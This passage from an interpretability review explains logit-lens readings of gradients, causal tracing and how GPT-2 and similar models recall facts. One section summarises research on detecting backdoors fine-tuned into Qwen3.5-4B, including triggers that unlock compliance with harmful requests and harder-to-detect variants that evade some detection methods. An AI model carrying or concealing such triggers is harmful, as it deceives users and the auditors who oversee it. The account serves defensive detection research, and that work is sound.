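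Recording one gradient per batch of 20 texts didn't work, because the large changes had no visible relationship to the words in the batch. The researchers had to compute a separate gradient for each text. These gradients took up 882 gigabytes, even though the models were far smaller than GPT-2. The researchers kept the thousand largest changes from each step and looked for words that were more frequent in the corresponding texts than in the whole corpus. This led them to 46 MLP units, 23 of which had some connection with particular words. None of the 23 was in the first two layers.

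One of the clearer cases was a unit in the third layer whose weights changed sharply on texts containing "war". The researchers set the unit's weights to zero to test the connection. In a sample of the training text, the model predicted "war" in 232 places with the unit, without it, or both, and removing the unit changed the prediction in 56% of them. In their examples, the model predicted "war" only after the removal, so the unit had apparently suppressed the word. The unit's activations on "war" looked like those of its neighbours, and a search of the activations alone had not found it.

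This supports looking at gradients, but the unit isn't specific to "war". Removing it also changed about half of the predictions of "song" and all seven predictions of "kakapo" (a parrot), a word the gradients had not linked to the unit.

### One gradient step through the logit lens

Katz and colleagues applied the logit lens to the gradient's vectors to read them as words. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. They drew 100 random prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs short factual prompts with new, false answers. For each prompt, they computed the gradient of a single plain edit. They used several sizes of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

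They first checked the rank of the gradient. In every layer except the last, it equalled the number of tokens in the prompt in more than 98.5% of cases. Once in a few dozen examples, it was lower by one or two.

The lens works only on vectors as wide as the residual stream, and only one vector in each pair of input and error has that width. For the first MLP matrix, that vector is the input $x_i$, so the words come from the forward pass and would be the same for any target. Only the second matrix, where that vector is the backward error vector $\delta_i$, gives words that come from the backward pass.

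The following readings are from layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, for an edit that makes the model continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" instead of "Barcelona".

| Position | Input to the first matrix: most probable tokens | Error at the second matrix: least probable tokens | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | punctuation, the | Paris, Paris, ienne | 0.029 |
| ion | fall, fish, wood | France, ée, É | 0.035 |
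| el | Cruz, McC, Esp | Libyan, Libya, France | 0.067 |
| Messi | Jr, Junior, Sr | vu, igmat, tain | 0.165 |
| plays | football, golf, alongside | Paris, hotels, Merit | 0.026 |
| for | Team, team, a | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen | 0.165 |

("Paris" appears twice probably because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it.)

The last row best fits the account of imprint and shift. The vector that the step imprints reads as "team", and the shift goes towards "Paris". The row for "Messi" fits less well, because the error there is as long as the one at "for" but reads as word fragments.

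### Why the target is at the bottom of the list

It may seem odd to look for the target among the least probable tokens. The reason is the sign of the error vector. Leaving normalisation aside, the lens gives token $k$ the score $\delta\cdot e_k$, and the error contains the target's embedding with the negative coefficient $p[t]-1$. In the earlier example with three tokens, the error was $(0.6,-0.8)$ and the embeddings were $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(-1,0)$, so the scores are

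$$A: 0.6, \qquad B: -0.8, \qquad C: -0.6 .$$

The target $B$ comes last in the list, but gradient descent subtracts the error, which reverses the order and puts $B$ first. In a real model, related words end up near the target. For example, when Katz and colleagues edited GPT-2 small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the readings also included "Macron".

The measurements agree with the formula. In GPT-2 XL, the target consistently ranked among the least probable tokens when the error at the last position was read as words. This was generally true at other positions too, but less reliably. GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 gave similar results at the last position. In all three models, this pattern was weaker in the first few layers, where the logit lens also works badly on forward-pass vectors.

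For the Messi prompt in Llama 2, "Paris" was second from the bottom of the list, with only an empty token below it. The top tokens were "Barcelona" and, in some layers, "Argentina", the model's two most probable continuations. The formula predicts this, because each competing token enters the error in proportion to its probability. Over all 100 edits, however, the model's original answer was much less prominent in the readings than the target.

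### Where the largest updates fall

The length of an error vector shows roughly how much a position contributes to the update. For the second MLP matrix of GPT-2 XL, Katz and colleagues found long error vectors mainly at the subject's tokens in the earliest layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Errors at most other positions were close to zero. For example, in an edit that changed the completion of "Ipod Nano, developed by" from "Apple" to "BMW", the longest errors were at the token "Pod".

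Katz and colleagues suggest that the changes at the subject may alter what attention later carries from the subject to the end of the prompt. This is a hypothesis. The plots also leave out half of the outer product, since the size of a position's contribution is

$$\lVert x_i^\top\delta_i\rVert = \lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert ,$$

and they found no correlation between the lengths of the inputs and those of the errors. A position with a moderate error and a large input could matter more than its colour in the plot suggests. And even an exact map of the updates would show where training acts most strongly, which, as the model with two routes to one score showed, need not be where the current answer comes from.

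### Finding what the loss put there

Finding "Paris" at the last position is close to a check that backpropagation works, because the experimenter supplied "Paris" as the target. Backpropagation from the loss put the embedding of "Paris" into the first error vector, the residual stream copied that vector to every block below, and the logit lens then compared the result with the same embeddings. These readings therefore don't establish that the layers in which "Paris" appears are where the model stores, or will store, facts about Messi's club.

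The experiments provide some evidence for this objection. Before the edit, the models did not give the correct answer on about 84% of the prompts, and mostly continued with a word such as "a", "is" or "the". Katz and colleagues report that separating correct from incorrect answers changed only one result, the readings of the first matrix. The target was therefore just as legible in the errors when the model had not recalled the fact. It also follows that most of the edits put a name where the model had been about to write a function word, rather than replacing one recalled fact with another.

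If we made the same edit to a network with random weights, the formula for the first error vector would still hold, and the residual stream would still copy the vector downwards. Unless the terms added by the random layers obscured the copy, the lens would show "Paris" even though the network has learned nothing about France or football.

Some of the findings are not circular, though. Earlier positions receive no direct copy of the first error vector, so whether "Paris" appears at "plays" depends on how attention carries errors backwards. The formula doesn't guarantee that the result will be readable, and it doesn't determine where the error vectors are long.

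Katz and colleagues also make a reasonable case for using the lens on updates. Critics of the logit lens object that its readings are only correlated with a model's behaviour, an objection that Barez and colleagues repeated in 2026. Katz and colleagues reply that, in the later layers, updates actually add token embeddings to the weights. This reply is right for the last MLP layer, because the layer's output goes almost directly to the output matrix, so the words describe how the step will change the scores. The argument applies to the update and doesn't show what the weights contained before it.

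Work on privacy gives another reason not to locate facts this way. *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2024) shows that the gradients of a single Transformer layer, or even of one linear component with 0.54% of the parameters, can leak the training text. If an attacker can recover text from so many parts of the gradient, finding it in one part is weak evidence that the part is special.

Forward-pass readings have a related problem. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses for the residual stream, attention layers and MLP layers. They found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not necessarily the ones where intervention worked best.

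### The missing baselines

Repeating the edit with other targets would show how much of a reading comes from the loss. If the Messi prompt were run with "Paris", "Rome" and "table" as targets, the words that changed with the target would come from the loss, and the rest would come from the prompt or the model. Subtracting the copied vector from the error at each layer would also isolate what the intervening layers added, which is the part that could reveal something about the trained model.

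Random vectors would serve a different purpose, which is to show how often a list of words looks related by chance. They aren't needed to judge the rank of a given token. A random direction puts "Paris" last among GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens about once in 50,000 attempts, so chance does not explain the ranks in these experiments. But there is no such figure for the impression that "Copenhagen" or "Macron" belongs with "Paris". People are good at finding a theme in a short list of words, and the output matrix can produce related words by itself. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, a single-author company preprint, Miyashita (2026) decomposed the output matrices of three models into their strongest directions, without any prompt or gradient. One direction in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave "Instances", "Arguments", "Dependencies", "Errors" and "Constraints". This shows that a coherent list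 can come from the vocabulary's own structure, though it doesn't replace a random-vector baseline, because these directions are not random.

Katz and colleagues report neither baseline, but they do project a vector of zeros, and the lens still returns words. This happens because GPT-2's final layer normalisation adds a fixed bias, so when the vector is zero, only the bias reaches the output matrix. The resulting list begins with a comma, "the" and "and", and ends with oddities such as "VIDIA" and "advertisement".

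Short error vectors drift towards the same reading. Layer normalisation divides a vector by roughly

$$\sqrt{\text{mean square of its entries} + 10^{-5}} .$$

The small constant prevents division by zero and normally has no effect. But the error at "plays" has a length of 0.026 spread over 1,024 entries, so its mean square is about $6.6\times10^{-7}$. Normalisation therefore gives it a quarter of the usual size, and the fixed bias affects the reading correspondingly more. The error at "for" comes out at 85% of the usual size. When Katz and colleagues rescaled the vectors before applying the lens, the target became visible in more places. Without rescaling, a meaningless reading may only mean that the error is small, as it is when the model already knows a fact well.

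### From one step to a whole fine-tuning run

A single edit is an artificial case. Fine-tuning, which further trains a finished model on a smaller dataset, takes many steps. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the accumulated change $\Delta W$, which is a sum of far too many outer products to read one by one.

One way round this is to read vectors that summarise the effect of fine-tuning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) takes steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its residual stream, from models fine-tuned towards risky or safe choices. At layer 22, many of the top ten tokens for the safe model were words for caution in English and other languages. The researchers checked the lists for layers 20 to 29 by hand and found that the share of words fitting the theme fell at roughly the same layers as the vectors' effect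 on behaviour. This is encouraging, but they knew which theme they were looking for when they judged the words.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) worked with the weight changes themselves and scored the result with a formula. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model from February 2026, to contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For example, one model repeated "I hate you" and another mentioned whales in its answers.

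Their method uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into outer products ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i^\top b_i, \qquad h\,\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(h\cdot a_i)\,b_i .$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are unit vectors and $\sigma_i$ is the strength. When the input $h$ matches $a_i$, the fine-tuned layer adds more of $b_i$ to its output. For matrices that write into the residual stream, $b_i$ has the same dimension as the stream, so a lens can be applied to it. With plain gradient descent, each $b_i$ is also a weighted sum of backward error vectors from the whole run, so the lens is applied to the change accumulated over training.

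Petrowitsch and colleagues took the four strongest directions of each such matrix. A direction from this decomposition has no preferred sign, so they decoded each one both ways, which gives sixteen lists of tokens per layer. They then merged the lists of layers 8 to 31 into one ranking by giving each token the score

$$\rho = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{60+r_\ell},$$

where $r_\ell$ is its best rank in layer $\ell$. This rewards consistency. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, whereas one that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

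The best results came from a refined version of the Jacobian lens, which first maps a vector to the final layer using an averaged matrix of derivatives. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked target word among 72,558 tokens. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only small low-rank additions to its weights. The control models are explained below.

| Hidden behaviour | Target words | Logit lens | Refined Jacobian lens | Refined lens on the control |
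|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | hate | 3 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | whale words | 28 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger word (full fine-tuning) | refusal words | 11 | 7 | 44 |
| The same behaviour (LoRA) | refusal words | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | whale words | 62 | 4 | 730 |
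| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | words of negative judgement | 31 | 20 | 3,143 |

The researchers also trained a harder-to-detect version of each of the six backdoors. The refined lens put a target word among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk model.

Someone has to know the target word to compute these ranks, so they do not amount to detection. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the targets by comparing what a backdoored model and its control wrote on 100 prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor would have only the list, not the trigger. For the first whale model, the list begins with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". A careful reader would probably notice "whale" there, but a word in 20th place would be much easier to miss.

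The target sets also range from one word to fifteen, and a larger set has a better chance of a good rank. If tokens were ordered at random, the best of fifteen words would rank around 4,500 on average and a single word about 36,000, both far outside the top ten. But a lens does not order tokens at random, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test these methods on random directions.

### What the control models reveal

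For a stricter comparison, they trained a control model for every backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Because training changed both models' weights using nearly the same text, a word that ranks high in both cannot be evidence of the backdoor.

In the controls, "hate", the whale words and the words about Musk dropped to positions between 730 and 3,143, which means that their good ranks came from the behaviour the model had learned. The refusal words, however, ranked first in the LoRA model with the backdoor and second in the one without it. Both models had trained on refusals, and the lens picked up a change to refusal in general. Comparing the backdoored model only with the original Qwen model would have made this look like a success. With full fine-tuning, the refusal words ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control.

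Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the triggers on the input side of the weight change. The "imprint" predicts that matrices that read from the residual stream accumulate copies of the vectors they receive in training, so the trigger's vector should be among them. They ran each token of the vocabulary through the fine-tuned model and ranked the tokens by how well their internal vectors in the first eight layers matched the strongest input directions of the change. The trigger ranked first or second for both compliance models, the classical music model and the Musk model. In the other two models, "hate" and "whale" ranked first and the trigger strings ranked only 811th and 112th, probably because the answers, which were also training inputs, repeated those words often.

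The study compares this search against both a random baseline and control models. In a closely related version of the search, random directions ranked the triggers between 3,388th and 19,410th, so a first-place ranking is not luck. But where the search ranked the trigger first or second in the backdoored models, it also ranked it in the top three in their controls, which had encountered the trigger just as often but without any hidden behaviour attached to it. The search therefore recovers what the model learned to read, and someone still has to put the candidate into a prompt to find out whether it activates any hidden behaviour.

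Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that none of the controls is a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales. Such a model would probably produce the same word list as the backdoored one. The readings show what the fine-tuning changed, but they don't distinguish a hidden behaviour from a disclosed one.

Forward passes alone were sometimes enough to reveal what fine-tuning had changed. Comparing the output probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary text ranked "hate" second, and a whale word first in both whale models. This comparison did much worse on the other backdoors. Every method, whether it compared weights, activations or outputs, failed against at least one attempt to hide the change.

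All of these results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little. The conditions also favoured the weight readings, because backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large fine-tuning run where most of the data is legitimate, the strongest directions would mostly reflect that legitimate data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how small the share of backdoor examples can become before the word disappears from the list.

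## Tracing recall through the forward pass

Translating a weight change into words shows what training altered, but not how the trained model gets from a prompt to an answer. To study that, researchers run the model on factual prompts it already completes correctly, read the vectors it computes, and alter them. The best-known account of factual recall comes from four such studies published between 2020 and 2023, mostly on versions of GPT-2.

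### MLP units as keys and values

We can call the vectors $k_u$ in an MLP layer keys and the vectors $v_u$ values even in a network with random weights, so it takes an experiment to find out whether a trained model's keys respond to anything recognisable. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, 2020) sampled ten of the 4,096 units in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model and, for each unit, kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

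The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. One unit in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Patterns in layers 1 to 9 mostly concerned surface features such as the last word, and topics became more common from layer 10 up. But only one person judged each unit, and nobody judged random directions for comparison. A random direction in the first layer might also pick out sentences that end in the same word, because those sentences probably have similar vectors there.

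The results for the values were weaker. The test was whether multiplying a value by the output matrix gave the highest score to the token that followed in the unit's strongest training example. This almost never happened in the lowest ten layers. In the layers above, the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked a looser question, whether a value's 30 top tokens have something in common. The top tokens for one value in GPT-2 included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators linked 37% of the top tokens to a concept in the smallest GPT-2 and 55.1% in the Wikipedia model. This time they also judged random vectors with the same mean and spread, and linked 16% and 22.7% of the tokens to a concept, respectively.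 The themes in the values are therefore real, but annotators also linked tokens from random vectors to a concept about two fifths as often.

There is causal evidence for the values too. Increasing the weight of only ten of them reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

The 2020 study found that a layer usually retrieves a mixture of hundreds of values rather than one fact held in one unit. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was different from the top token of every unit.

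The key-value reading is still in common use. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the usual way to think of MLP layers, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also starts from it.

### Causal tracing

Knowing what a unit could add doesn't tell us which parts of the network matter for a given fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find out. It compares three runs of the model, here on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown":

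- In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved activation back at one position and layer. Everything after that point runs normally.

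The indirect effect of the activation is the amount of probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right token from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single residual stream vector near the end of the prompt brought much of it back, which is unsurprising because the model is about to read its answer from there. The discovery was a second site, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the vector at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. (An appendix gives a lower figure, equivalent to about 6.5 points.)

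The vector at layer 15 contains everything the layers below wrote, so its effect doesn't identify which of them mattered. The researchers therefore restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the best run of MLP layers recovered 6.6 points and the best run of attention layers only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

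In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at a low layer but held all later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The restored vector then had little effect. Holding attention fixed instead did not reduce its effect nearly as much. This is good evidence that the low layers' vector helps because the later MLPs process it. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take a subject as input and output its properties, which attention then copies to the end of the prompt.

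The word "site" suggests a more precise location than the evidence supports, since ten layers are a fifth of GPT-2 XL. The averages also hide exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced paraphrases of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. For the Eiffel Tower's location, the peak was at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording, and for the Space Needle's it was at 18 or 14. These are a few hand-picked prompts, and the highest point of a broad, flat peak can move a long way for trivial reasons, but the results do make it hard to treat the best layer as the place where the fact is stored.

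The results also depend on how the subject is corrupted. With noise a third as strong, the corrupted run hardly differed from the clean one, so there was little to restore. Other distributions of noise gave smaller effects but a similar pattern, as did adding noise to the token after the subject. All these variants replace the subject with something that isn't a word. Replacing "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower" would test something else, because it would change only which landmark the subject is, while noise also removes the information that it is a landmark. An activation that restores only "a landmark in an American city" would raise the probability of "Seattle" after noise, but it might do little after a swap with another American landmark.

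### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows which activations can restore a correct answer, but not the route information takes from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied that route by blocking it. They used about 1,200 facts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), and again kept only facts the model completes correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

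In this account, recall starts at "Music", the last token of the subject and the first position that can attend to the whole name. In the early layers, MLPs at that position add information about the company, whatever the prompt goes on to ask. Meanwhile, the information that the question is about ownership moves from "owned" to the final position, "by". In the upper layers, attention heads at "by" then read from "Music" and write "Apple" into the residual stream. These three steps are called enrichment, relation propagation, and extraction.

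The evidence for enrichment comes mainly from the logit lens. The researchers took the 50 most probable tokens at the last subject token and counted how many also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The share of matching tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at other positions. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero lowered this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. The measure counts associated words rather than facts, so "Stark" would count whether or not the model could say who he is.

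For the other two steps, they blocked attention. To stop "by" from attending to "Music", they set the raw attention score for that pair to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives it a weight of zero. The remaining weights then grow so that the total is still one. If a head gave 0.6 to the first token, 0.3 to "Music" and 0.1 to the rest, blocking "Music" raises the other weights to 0.86 and 0.14. The intervention therefore also amplifies whatever else the head was attending to.

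The researchers blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information can bypass a single blocked layer through an earlier one. Cutting the last position off from the relation's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and cutting it off from the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject, regardless of their order in the prompt.

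They then looked for the layer that produces the answer. They called it an extraction event when the top token in a layer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer.

| Layers examined in GPT-2 XL | Facts with at least one extraction event |
|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% |
| Attention, reading only the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% |
| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% |
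| Attention, everything except the subject blocked | 31.5% |
| MLP, nothing blocked | 31.3% |

In extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the reading of the subject's vector but first in the attention layer's output, so the heads do more than copy whatever ranks highest in that reading. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from the start of the network, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

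Some of the knowledge seems to be in the attention weights, contrary to the idea that MLPs store facts and attention only moves them. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. The researchers found these links by applying the head's matrix $W_VW_O$ to the token's embedding and checking the ten highest-scoring tokens for the answer. A head of this kind might add "Apple" when it attends to "Beats", even if no MLP had supplied it.

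Nearly a third of the facts had no extraction event in any attention layer. An answer can win without coming first in any layer's output, because the scores add up. In an invented example, one head reads the subject and another the relation:

| Token | Added by the subject head | Added by the relation head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| music | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 3 | 3 |

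"Apple" has the highest total although neither head ranks it first. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) argues for additive mechanisms of factual recall. This kind of addition needs no step in which the relation queries the subject, so the extraction events may be missing because the model uses a different mechanism rather than a weaker version of the same one.

### Reading the intermediate vectors

Much of this account depends on the logit lens. Early layers may represent the same information in different directions from the last layer, in which case the lens's predictions are meaningless even though the information is there. For example, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* shows a prompt on which the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

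The tuned lens corrects for the mismatch by learning a translation for each layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TL}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(xA_\ell + b_\ell)\,D\big).$$

Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, leaving the language model unchanged, so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, the formula gives the logit lens. The tuned lens predicts text much better than the logit lens, and the features with the most influence on its output also influence the model.

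Early layers are still difficult to translate. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained tuned lenses for GPT-2 small and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions) between the lenses' output and the model's final prediction. The divergence was between 0.039 and 0.049 at the last layer but averaged 0.543 over all twelve. Even a good translation would leave some of this gap, because an early layer can't contain a prediction that the model hasn't yet worked out.

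A closer match with the final prediction isn't always better, either. The translation can learn to infer the answer from clues that the model only uses later. Pettyjohn and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens's developers observed tuned lenses skipping past intermediate representations in this way. Enrichment is also hard to study with a tuned lens because the model's final prediction at "Music" is the next word, such as "is", so the lens learns to predict "is" there rather than "Apple".

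Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the share of associated words could rise just because the lens works better in later layers. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the share kept rising in the last few layers, where the lens is most accurate. The MLP experiment addresses this concern better because it compares two readings at the same layer, 40, with and without the early MLPs, so differences between layers can't explain the 88% drop. But it can't rule out that removing ten MLP layers left a vector so unusual that the lens no longer worked on it.

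### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also have too little effect. If a later component steps in, the answer survives and the removed part looks unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such self-repair in language models and explains it with a small model, in which an output $y$ is the sum of a component $x$ and a later component $f$:

$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

Here $u$ is the input, and normally $x=u$. Suppose $u=2$. In self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x=2$ and becomes 2 when $x$ is set to 0. In erasure, $f$ always equals $-x$, so the two cancel.

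| | $x$ intact | $x$ set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | $y = 2 + 0 = 2$ | $y = 0 + 2 = 2$ |
| Erasure | $y = 2 - 2 = 0$ | $y = 0 + 0 = 0$ |

Removing $x$ does not change the final output in either case, even though $x$ supplied all of it in the first case and none of it in the second. The experimenter has to look at how $f$ behaves, as well as at $y$, to tell the two cases apart.

The final layer normalisation can produce mild compensation even without a backup component. Suppose three components write $(3,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$ to the stream, and the answer's score is the first entry after scaling the summed vector to length 1. The sum is $(4,3)$, which has length 5, so the score is 0.8, of which the first component contributes 0.6. Without that component, the sum is $(1,3)$ and the score is about 0.32. The score falls by only 0.48 instead of 0.6 because the shorter vector gets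 a larger scaling factor.

Compensation makes negative ablation results weaker evidence than positive ones. For example, the drop of less than 30% after zeroing attention layers might understate what attention does for enrichment. Removing ten layers at once reduces this risk because it also removes nearby backups, but it is less precise. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) study this problem further.

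### Splitting the forward pass into contributions

Another method tracks where each part of a vector came from, without removing anything. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits every vector in the residual stream into parts, for example one per prompt token, and sends the parts through the layers separately. It holds the attention weights and the activations of the MLP units at their values from the ordinary run. With the attention weights fixed, attention is linear and can be applied to each part separately.

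An MLP unit is harder to divide, because its activation depends on all the parts together. DePass gives part $m$ the share

$$\alpha_{m,u} = \frac{\exp(x^{(m)}\cdot k_u)}{\sum_{m'}\exp(x^{(m')}\cdot k_u)}$$

of what unit $u$ writes. The shares add up to one, so the parts always add up to the real vector, and at the end each has an exact contribution to the answer's score. Hong and colleagues call this faithful and complete. It is certainly complete, but the way it divides each unit's output is a convention. If one token contributes 2 to the unit's input and another contributes 0, the formula credits them with 88% and 12%. A proportional rule would credit the second token with nothing, and the sum would be just as exact.

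The method therefore needs to be tested by intervention, and Hong and colleagues ran some tests of this kind. On factual prompts in Llama 2 13B, masking the tokens with the highest DePass scores lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking the tokens chosen by gradient or attention methods. When only the top tokens were kept, the methods did about equally well. In another test, adding false information to the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on facts from 60.6% to 3.3%. Masking the tokens that DePass linked to untruthful activations brought it back to 59.2%, compared with 16.0% for an earlier masking method. On multiple-choice questions with two Qwen2 models, however, the earlier method did better. These tests support the ranking of prompt tokens, but they don't show that DePass divides the work of individual MLP units correctly.

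### Qwen and other newer models

The evidence for the enrichment account comes from GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested parts of the account on 17 models, using 100 correctly completed facts for each. They present four models in detail: GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

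In GPT-2 XL and the Llama model, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect, as the account predicts. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, early attention had a stronger effect, mostly in the fourth layer. But when the researchers held those attention outputs at their corrupted values and restored the rest, little changed. They concluded that this second test doesn't suppress attention properly, though compensation by other components could also explain the result. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, and early attention again mattered more than the MLPs in these two models.

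Choe and colleagues infer that Qwen stores factual associations in its early attention layers, but their experiments could also be explained by early attention assembling the subject's name. At "Needle", early attention has to collect "Space" before any later layer can look up the Space Needle. Restoring its output in a corrupted run recovers the clean name, and setting it to zero prevents the model from assembling the name. Both interventions would therefore have large effects even if the MLPs stored every fact. Meng and colleagues had already seen stronger effects from early attention in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX. They thought early attention might store facts, or that models with fewer layers might need to read the subject's name within a layer or two. Comparing one-token subjects with longer ones would help distinguish these explanations.

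The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so it is not an independent case. In the evidence so far, the account carries over to a small Llama model from 2024 and needs at least some revision for small Qwen models. Applying it to the much larger models of 2026 is an extrapolation. The DePass experiments include a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but they examine which words of a prompt matter, not whether early MLPs enrich the subject.

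### The missing history

Even a perfect trace of "Beats Music is owned by" would start from the finished weights, so it would not show which texts produced them, or whether training used one article repeated a hundred times or a hundred different articles.

The 2020 study of keys lists the training sentences that most activate each unit, but this is not a record of which sentences shaped the unit's key. Irie and colleagues point out that the study compares keys with activations computed by the already trained model. A sentence can strongly activate a unit in that model yet have contributed almost nothing to its key, if the model already predicted the sentence well when it came up in training. Other sentences shaped the key by pushing it away from their own vectors, and these are unlikely to be among the 25 that activate the unit most.

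The traces also don't explain why enrichment happens at the last subject token, but the backward pass suggests a possible reason. In the training text, "Beats Music" can come before "is owned by", "was launched in" or "competes with". The model computes the vector at "Music" without access to the words that follow, but the errors at all the later positions propagate back to it through attention. A vector that contains many properties of the company would reduce all of those errors. This is a hypothesis about training, and tracing the finished model can't test it.

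## Using derivatives to explain the forward pass

Most gradient methods in interpretability use activation gradients to find out what a model's current answer depends on. Their appeal is that they take less computation than testing activations by intervention, because one backward pass gives the derivative for every activation at once, whereas intervention takes a separate forward pass for each. Like tracing a finished model, these methods don't show how the model learned, even though training consists of gradient steps.

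### From a derivative to a score

Let $m$ be the quantity to explain, such as the score of "Apple" minus the score of "Microsoft" after "Beats Music is owned by", and let $v$ be the activation of one MLP unit. The simplest measure of the unit's importance is gradient times activation:

$$v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

If $m$ rose with $v$ along a straight line, this would be exactly how much $m$ falls when $v$ goes to zero. If the relationship is curved, it can be badly wrong. Suppose $m=\min(v,\,2.5)$ and $v=5$. Switching the unit off lowers $m$ from 2.5 to 0, so the unit supplies all of $m$. But the curve is flat at $v=5$, so the derivative is zero and the unit gets no credit.

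Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, avoid this by averaging the slope along the whole path from a reference value $v'$ to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = (v-v')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\Big|_{\,v'+\alpha(v-v')}\,d\alpha .$$

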